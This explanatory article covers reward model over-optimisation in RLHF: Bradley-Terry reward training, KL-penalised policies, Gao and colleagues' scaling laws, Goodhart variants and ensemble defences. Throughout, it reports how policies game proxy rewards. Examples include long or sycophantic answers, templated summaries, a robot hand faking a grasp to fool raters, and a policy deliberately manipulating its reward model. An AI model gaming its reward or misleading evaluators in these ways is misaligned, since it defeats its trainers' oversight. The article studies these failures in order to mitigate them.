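# Reward model over-optimisation in RLHF, and the coupling between reward and policy models

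## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A language model is first trained to predict the next words in a text, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. RLHF is one of the steps developers use to turn it into an assistant. OpenAI established the usual three-stage recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022 and then used the same methods for ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training stages, which also includes newer training that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

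RLHF is used for tasks where no program can check the output. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply to a worried student, but most people can compare two replies and say which is better. RLHF trains a second model, the reward model, to imitate such judgements, and then trains the language model to score well with it. This can go wrong because the reward model imitates human judges imperfectly, and training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake.

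### From human comparisons to a reward model

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the language model to reproduce them word by word. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT. The resulting model can follow instructions and is the starting point for the later stages. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and the fine-tuned version is the *reference policy*.

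Developers could stop there and collect more example answers, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives several reasons why they don't. Good examples are slow and expensive to write. Qualities such as tone, politeness or safety rarely have a single correct answer to copy. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

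The second stage collects comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. The label records only which answer won, so a model trained on many such labels has to infer which of these features led to the choice.

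The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network so that the choices the raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

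$$-\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \text{ beats } y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)$$

If the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 and the network barely changes. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing, and a reward of 3.7 has no meaning by itself.

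This step compresses a prompt and its answer into a single number. In a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, the network represents them as 4,096 numbers and computes the reward from those. The basic version also assumes that all raters share the same scale of values. Liu and colleagues point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the rewards.

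### Training the policy against the reward

In the third stage the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy, so that the objective, averaged over prompts, becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

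The first term is the expected reward of the policy π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows quickly when the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gave. The weight λ, which many papers write as β or τ, sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty protects abilities the model already has and keeps the policy near the kind of answer the reward model was trained on.

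This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The formula multiplies the probability the reference policy gave to each answer by exp(η × reward), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities again add up to one. To prove that this is the best policy, we divide the objective by −λ, which turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − ηr. That average equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side of the formula, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the average is smallest when π equals the distribution on the right-hand side.

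The quantity η is the optimisation strength. At η = 0 the policy is the same as the reference policy. As η grows, the odds between any two answers shift by a factor of exp(η × the difference in their rewards), and in the limit all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

Developers cannot compute this solution directly for a real language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so they use training to approximate it. InstructGPT and many later systems use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO then samples again from the updated policy, and this repeated sampling takes a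 lot of compute. Direct preference optimisation needs less compute because it rearranges the exact solution to use the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward, and trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The reference policy generates n answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the original ones, so one can still measure their KL divergence from the reference policy, and increasing n is analogous to increasing η. According to Lambert, PPO typically moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n does.

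### Three answers worked by hand

A small example, adapted from appendix B.5 of *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), shows how RLHF can fail. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is good, with a true quality of 0.9, B is mediocre, at 0.6, and C is poor, at 0.4. The reference policy gives A and B with probability 0.49 each, and C with probability only 0.02.

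The reward model is partly right, because its score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature that correlated with raters' choices in the training data. Only C has that feature. The rewards are 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C, so the model correctly ranks A above B but wrongly ranks C above both.

At η = 10 the three multipliers are e^5.4, e^3.6 and e^6.4, or about 221, 37 and 602. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 108.5, 17.9 and 12.0, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09. Expected quality is then 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.4, or about 0.82, up from 0.74 at the start. The same calculation at other strengths fills in the rest:

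| Optimisation strength η | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy reward | Expected true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

Optimisation improves expected quality at first because nearly all the probability is on A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly. C's probability relative to A grows by a factor of exp(0.1η), but C starts 24.5 times less likely than A, so this growth has little effect early on. Expected quality peaks near η = 11 and returns to its starting value by about η = 24. At η = 32, C becomes the most likely answer. As η grows without limit, expected quality falls towards 0.4, the quality of C.

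Someone watching the training run would see none of this, because the mean reward rises from the first row of the table to the last. It has to rise because its derivative with respect to η is the variance of the reward under the current policy, which cannot be negative. The derivative of true quality is the *covariance* of quality and reward under the current policy, which can have either sign. It is positive while the policy mostly chooses between A and B, and negative once it mostly chooses between A and C.

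The KL penalty doesn't prevent the slide either, because it is subtracted from the reward and a larger gain in reward outweighs it. At η = 50 the penalty's weight λ is 0.02, so moving all the way to a policy that answers C 86% of the time incurs a penalty of only 0.06, while the reward rises by 0.17. The penalty also doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, so it would be the same for a move of that size towards an excellent but rare answer.

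Under best-of-n, expected quality also rises and then falls as n grows. With n = 4, C appears among the draws only about 8% of the time, and expected quality rises to 0.84. With n = 100, C appears 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so expected quality falls to 0.47. Gans argues for keeping a broad base model and selecting among its answers at the time of use, because the developer can then change the selection rule when the goal changes. That is a sensible reason to prefer best-of-n, but the method still gives no protection against a selection rule that is wrong from the start.

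Over-optimisation lowers quality only when the reward model is wrong and the policy is optimised strongly enough against it. Gans proves that when the reward equals true quality, reweighting by exp(η × reward) never lowers expected quality, however large η is.

### Over-optimisation, reward hacking and overfitting

The score from the reward model is the *proxy reward*. The human judgement it stands in for is the *true reward*. *Over-optimisation* means optimising the proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall, which in the example happens near η = 11. Lambert describes this rise and fall as recurring in RLHF training, and researchers have measured its shape in experiments. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

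In *reward hacking*, the behaviour behind the curve, the policy gains proxy reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. Lambert gives two examples from language models: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping more, and repeated rare words or word fragments that raise the score because of an accident in the reward model's training. Agreeing with a user who is wrong can work in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects such cases to the training data. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Answer C, which makes up 2% of the reference policy's output, is an answer of this kind.

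Both terms differ from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does worse on new examples of the same task. The policy at η = 50 has memorised nothing. If it generates new answers to the same prompt, they will again earn a higher reward than the reference policy's answers did. It has become better at the proxy, but the proxy is wrong. Testing on held-out prompts, the usual check for overfitting, would therefore miss the problem if the same reward model scored the answers. Overfitting can still occur one stage earlier, because a reward model may memorise quirks of its comparisons. Developers commonly limit this by training reward models for a single pass over the data, but any remaining errors carry over to the policy.

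### Two gaps, and the coupling between the models

A reward model's scores can depart from what the example calls "true quality" in two ways. First, they can differ from the raters' judgments. The model was trained on a finite number of comparisons between answers from particular policies, so it may give a high score to an answer that every rater would immediately reject. More comparisons can narrow this gap, especially comparisons of the answers the policy now gives.

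The second gap is between what raters prefer and what is true. A rater who did not know who governed South Africa would have had to choose between the two PRISM answers by their tone and length. If raters reliably favour a confident error over an awkward correction, even a perfect reward model will reproduce that preference, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. The arithmetic of the three answers is the same for both gaps, but the remedies differ. An experiment that treats human choices as the final standard can detect only the first gap.

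*Coupling* means that a reward model's errors and usefulness depend on the policy it trains, and that the policy's behaviour depends on the reward model.

The three-answer example shows how strongly a reward model's accuracy can depend on the policy. When two different answers are drawn from the reference policy, the reward model ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because the pair is nearly always A and B. With the policy at η = 50, the pair is nearly always A and C, and the reward model is wrong almost every time, even though its scores have not changed. The outcome also depends on the reference policy. If it had given C a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the same reward model at η = 50 would have left expected quality at 0.71 instead of 0.47. This example was constructed to fail, and experiments are needed to establish how far real reward models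 depend on their policies in this way.

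## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judges

The rise and fall in the three-answer example also appears when people judge the output of real language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. To test how far they could optimise against their reward model, they used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of it, each with a different KL penalty λ. Labellers then compared the results with summaries the original posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, the labellers' approval fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

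One heavily optimised policy, at a KL divergence of about 250, wrote nearly every summary to the same template. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about an idle employee and a roommate's rent used the same stock phrases, though all three still roughly conveyed the gist of the posts.

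Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often their larger reward model agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better. The two agreed on 70% of pairs from a policy with only supervised fine-tuning, and on 62% of pairs from a policy of the same size after RLHF. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the summaries in each pair had probably become harder for anyone to tell apart, and the reward model's drop may not be a sign of coupling.

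Asking people to judge every policy during training is slow and expensive, so in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a second reward model as the judge. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the model used for training giving the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

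This test catches errors that come from quirks in one half of the data. It misses errors that both halves produce, such as over-scoring long answers, which any model would learn from comparisons of this kind. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two reward models may fail together.

They also noticed that, for much of training, the proxy reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The exact solution for the KL-penalised policy shows why this should happen when the optimisation strength η is small. The mean reward then rises by about ηV, where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, and the KL divergence rises to about η²V/2. Eliminating η gives a gain of √(2V × KL). Bai and colleagues argue more generally that a small change to the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square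 of that size.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Measuring the whole curve with human judges would take a great many labels, because a fit needs many policies and neighbouring ones differ only slightly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model. They used it as a *gold reward model*, whose scores they treated as the truth. These scores replaced raters' choices when they trained new reward models and served as the true reward when they evaluated policies.

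Gao and colleagues used a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, as the reference policy. It generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. They made 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as they went.

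Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty in all but one experiment. Since reward scores have no natural zero, they shifted every reward model's scores so the reference policy's average was 0. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is an improvement of one standard deviation.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence that one can calculate without running anything. Let *u* be the share of the reference policy's answers that a given answer beats on proxy reward. For a single random answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below a given *u* only if all n do, which has probability *uⁿ*, so its density is *nuⁿ⁻¹*. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. Since log *u* averages −1/n for the best of n answers, the result, which Stiennon and colleagues had already used, is

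$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is about 6 when n = 1,000 and about 10 when n = 60,000. It depends only on n, not on the quality of the reward model.

### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and looked for simple curves that fitted the gold reward. For best-of-n they found

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

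and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ for each method and each proxy. This β is a fitted number, unrelated to the KL penalty that many papers also call β. In both laws, α determines the early gain, and β determines how soon errors in the proxy cancel it.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration puts the peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws per prompt. The rest of the curve looks like this:

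| d | KL divergence | Draws per prompt (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 196 billion | 0 |

With these numbers, going from 147 draws per prompt to 22,000 takes 150 times as much sampling compute and yields the same gold reward. Losing the whole gain would take 196 billion draws per prompt, so the compute required limits how much harm best-of-n can do here in practice.

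PPO has no such limit, because each further training step can move the policy further. The slope of the RL law is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of 20, with a gold reward of 1.8. The exponential makes the peak's location very sensitive to β. If a better reward model reduced β to 0.3, the peak would move to a KL divergence of 106 and the best gold reward would rise to 3.1. The same proportional cut in the best-of-n example, from 0.2 to 0.15, raises the best gold reward only from 1.25 to 1.67.

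The RL law can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope but extrapolated much worse. They also tried power laws, which needed an extra coefficient and were close to the logarithm at their best fit. Both laws describe measured curves, and nobody had derived them from a theory of how reward models fail.

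A curve chosen to fit existing data may fail on new data. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 well, although this sixtyfold increase in n only extends d from about 2.4 to 3.2. For RL, they fitted the law to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the law's form.

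The proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores. They eventually grew roughly linearly with d, as Bai and colleagues had found, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and the fits underestimated how high they would go.

The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, and gold scores on single prompts change erratically as n increases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the smaller proxies, a reward model with 12 million parameters, selected "A sponge" at n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

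### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For RL, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Developers can use these trends to estimate the peak gold reward for a larger reward model before training a policy against it.

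More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons instead of one only lowered the loss from 0.686 to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues expected larger reward models to pass the threshold with less data, but found that they didn't. This finding conflicted with other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to the set-up.

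The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. This leaves open how far to let a policy move when its proxy was trained on a given number of comparisons, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines. The proxy learns from those comparisons, so their number must affect both the gold reward at a given distance and the distance at which the gold reward peaks.

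Gao and colleagues also asked whether two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more data. They found weak evidence that the models would be. If this held generally, developers could judge a reward model's robustness without training a policy. But the experiment used only best-of-1,000 sampling, and the held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data. The result therefore doesn't show that held-out loss would predict robustness for a policy that tends to produce different kinds of responses.

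### Two sizes of policy

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's mistakes sooner, which would be a simple form of coupling. They optimised a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same 12-million-parameter proxy that they had used with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

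This is evidence against the idea that over-optimisation simply gets worse as the policy grows. Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the formula for the optimal policy, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward. On this view, a larger model imitates the people who wrote the demonstrations more accurately, but RLHF reweights its answers in the same way as a smaller model's.

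The evidence covers only two policy sizes, and both policies came from the GPT-3 series and learned from the same demonstrations. Keeping the lineage (the base model and training stages behind a policy) fixed was sensible for measuring the effect of size, but it left untested whether coupling depends on lineage. It could, because policies of different lineages may tend to produce different odd answers.

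### PPO, best-of-n and the KL penalty

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, about ten times as much according to Lambert in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. For best-of-n, the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence has no effect on the reward. A policy might switch from one phrasing to an equally good one, which would raise its KL divergence but leave both scores the same. A small, well-aimed change could instead alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

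KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, although it gives clean curves within each one. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

A separate experiment varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, although it is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping the training earlier. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

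Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings of the training algorithm. PPO already limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version, and this seemed to produce less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the reference policy, for reasons they could not explain.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The gold curve rises more slowly than the proxy curve and later turns down. Gao and colleagues interpret these two features using *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and the goal behind it.

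*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an unrelated random error. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward then favours answers that are good and also answers whose error happens to be large and positive, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. If both parts follow a normal distribution with mean zero, an answer with proxy reward *c* has an expected gold reward of

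$$c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, a proxy reward of 3 predicts a gold reward of 2.4, and a proxy reward of 6 predicts 4.8. The proxy overstates the improvement by a constant factor, but a higher proxy reward still predicts a better answer. This kind of noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but not why it would fall.

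That conclusion depends on large errors being very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines whether optimising the measure too far is merely useless for the goal or actively harms it. When the tail is long, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent answer.

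*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation moves into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Similarly, if longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model learns to score length highly. The policy then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised InstructGPT policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

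*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Informative answers tend to be long and good. If a policy makes its answers longer without adding information, the proxy reward goes up but the answers don't get better. The gold and proxy curves would look much like those for regressional Goodhart.

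*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the usual illustration, a possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The equivalent in RLHF would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that could.

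*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* links α mainly to regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d, so the difference between its slope and α indicates how much of the optimisation goes into selecting noise. The paper links β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because β produces the downturn, and interprets the decline of β in larger reward models as growing robustness outside the training data.

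This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments didn't isolate either effect, for instance by adding known noise to the labels and checking which coefficient changed. The two coefficients also aren't cleanly separate in the RL law. Because the law contains log d, measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of natural units would move part of β into α, but a real property of a reward model can't depend on the choice of units.

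### The predicted gain from retraining

If the downturn comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used the RL law to predict how much this would help. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers d/k and earns

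$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up k such rounds gives

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The benefit is largest when β is large, which is also when a fixed reward model does worst. Retraining leaves the αd term unchanged, so on this account it does not reduce the effect of ordinary noise.

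The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues justify adding the distances by pointing to their PPO runs, where KL divergence grew with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grew at a steady rate. Constant coefficients are harder to accept, because they imply that k rounds, each stopped at its own peak, would achieve k times the best gold reward of a single round. Improvements probably become harder to find as the answers get better, and Wang and colleagues report from later experiments that the gains shrink over successive rounds.

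The formula must also fail when k is very large. It then divides the total distance into tiny steps near d = 0, where the law's slope is infinite, so the predicted reward grows without limit. Gao and colleagues expected there to be a minimum useful distance per round but did not know what it was.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

The gold reward model always gives the same response the same score, and every comparison in the training data matches its scores. Human raters are much noisier. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. A developer working with human labels should therefore not expect the same threshold of 2,000 comparisons or the same fitted coefficients.

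The gold and proxy reward models are also more like each other than either is like a person. Both are GPT-3 networks, and Gao and colleagues note that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. If both models scored an answer too highly, the error would be counted as a real improvement, and over-optimisation would look milder than it is. The riddle gives some idea of the problem, because the gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55, a higher score than it gave "A sponge".

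The general shape of the curve has better support than the particular numbers. Stiennon and colleagues had already found a rise and fall with human judges, and Gao and colleagues saw similar curves with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline with direct preference optimisation, which trains no separate reward model, when they let the policy move far enough.

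The set-up cannot detect a difference between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved because their view was misleading. A gold reward model trained on such approvals would score the trick highly, and the gold curve would keep rising as the policy got better at it.

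## Making a fixed reward model harder to exploit

Gao and colleagues postponed over-optimisation by using a larger reward model or more comparisons. But a larger reward model has to start from a larger pretrained language model, and raters have to make the extra comparisons. Several groups have therefore tried to get more reliable scores from the same data and model size. They keep the reward model fixed during RL, which is simpler than updating it as the policy changes.

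### Scoring each answer several times

The best-known approach is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same answer. Models trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds may agree about ordinary answers and disagree about odd ones, so disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. Mean scoring takes the average. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

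$$R(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-w\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here k is the number of reward models, r̄ is their average score, and w is the weight of the penalty, which is the variance of the k scores.

The invented scores below show how the rules differ when w = 0.5. In this example, the first answer has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0.5 each.

| Answer | Five rewards | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
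|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Overrated by one model | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Overrated by all five | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

Mean scoring ranks the second answer above the first because one large error outweighs four correct scores. The two conservative rules avoid that mistake. All three rules rank the third answer highest.

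Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' set-up to openly available models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the gold reward model was a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human raters disagree at about that rate. They then trained five proxy reward models on the same data, each with 44 million parameters in the main runs. The proxies differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

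With best-of-n sampling, all three rules ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, mean scoring still over-optimised, but the two conservative rules did not, up to the largest n that Coste and colleagues could test, 12,500.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. With a small penalty of λ = 0.01, they prevented it for all 3,000 steps, with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2, and the policy then improved considerably less. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty did no more than early stopping, so the benefit here seems to depend on combining the penalty with an ensemble. A plausible explanation is that the ensemble removes the errors a policy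 would exploit soonest, and a weak penalty is then enough to keep the policy from exploiting the rest.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO. Under mean scoring with noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose by a factor of about 2.5, so the policy was moving towards answers that only some of the models overrated. Under uncertainty-weighted scoring, the variance rose by about 20%. An ensemble of four or five models gave most of the benefit, and the exact value of w mattered little.

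### Errors that every member shares

A policy that avoids disagreement among reward models moves towards answers they score alike, which can include answers they all score wrongly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such shared mistakes in *Helping or Herding*, using human comparisons instead of labels from a gold reward model. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. They built some ensembles from models with different pretraining runs, and others from models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' models did.

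Rewards have no fixed zero point, so in an ensemble of this kind one model's lowest score may not be comparable with another's. To correct this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations below one percentage point on both tasks that used human preferences. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including on answers that models from other runs scored lower. Bai and colleagues' two reward models also shared their pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the problem.

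Ensembles helped, most of all when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n summarisation with the three-billion-parameter models, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the reference policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% for one whose members did not. Averaging the members' scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, so the conservative rules had less of an advantage than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With RL, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose, though rarely for ensembles with varied pretraining. More of these declines showed up when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data.

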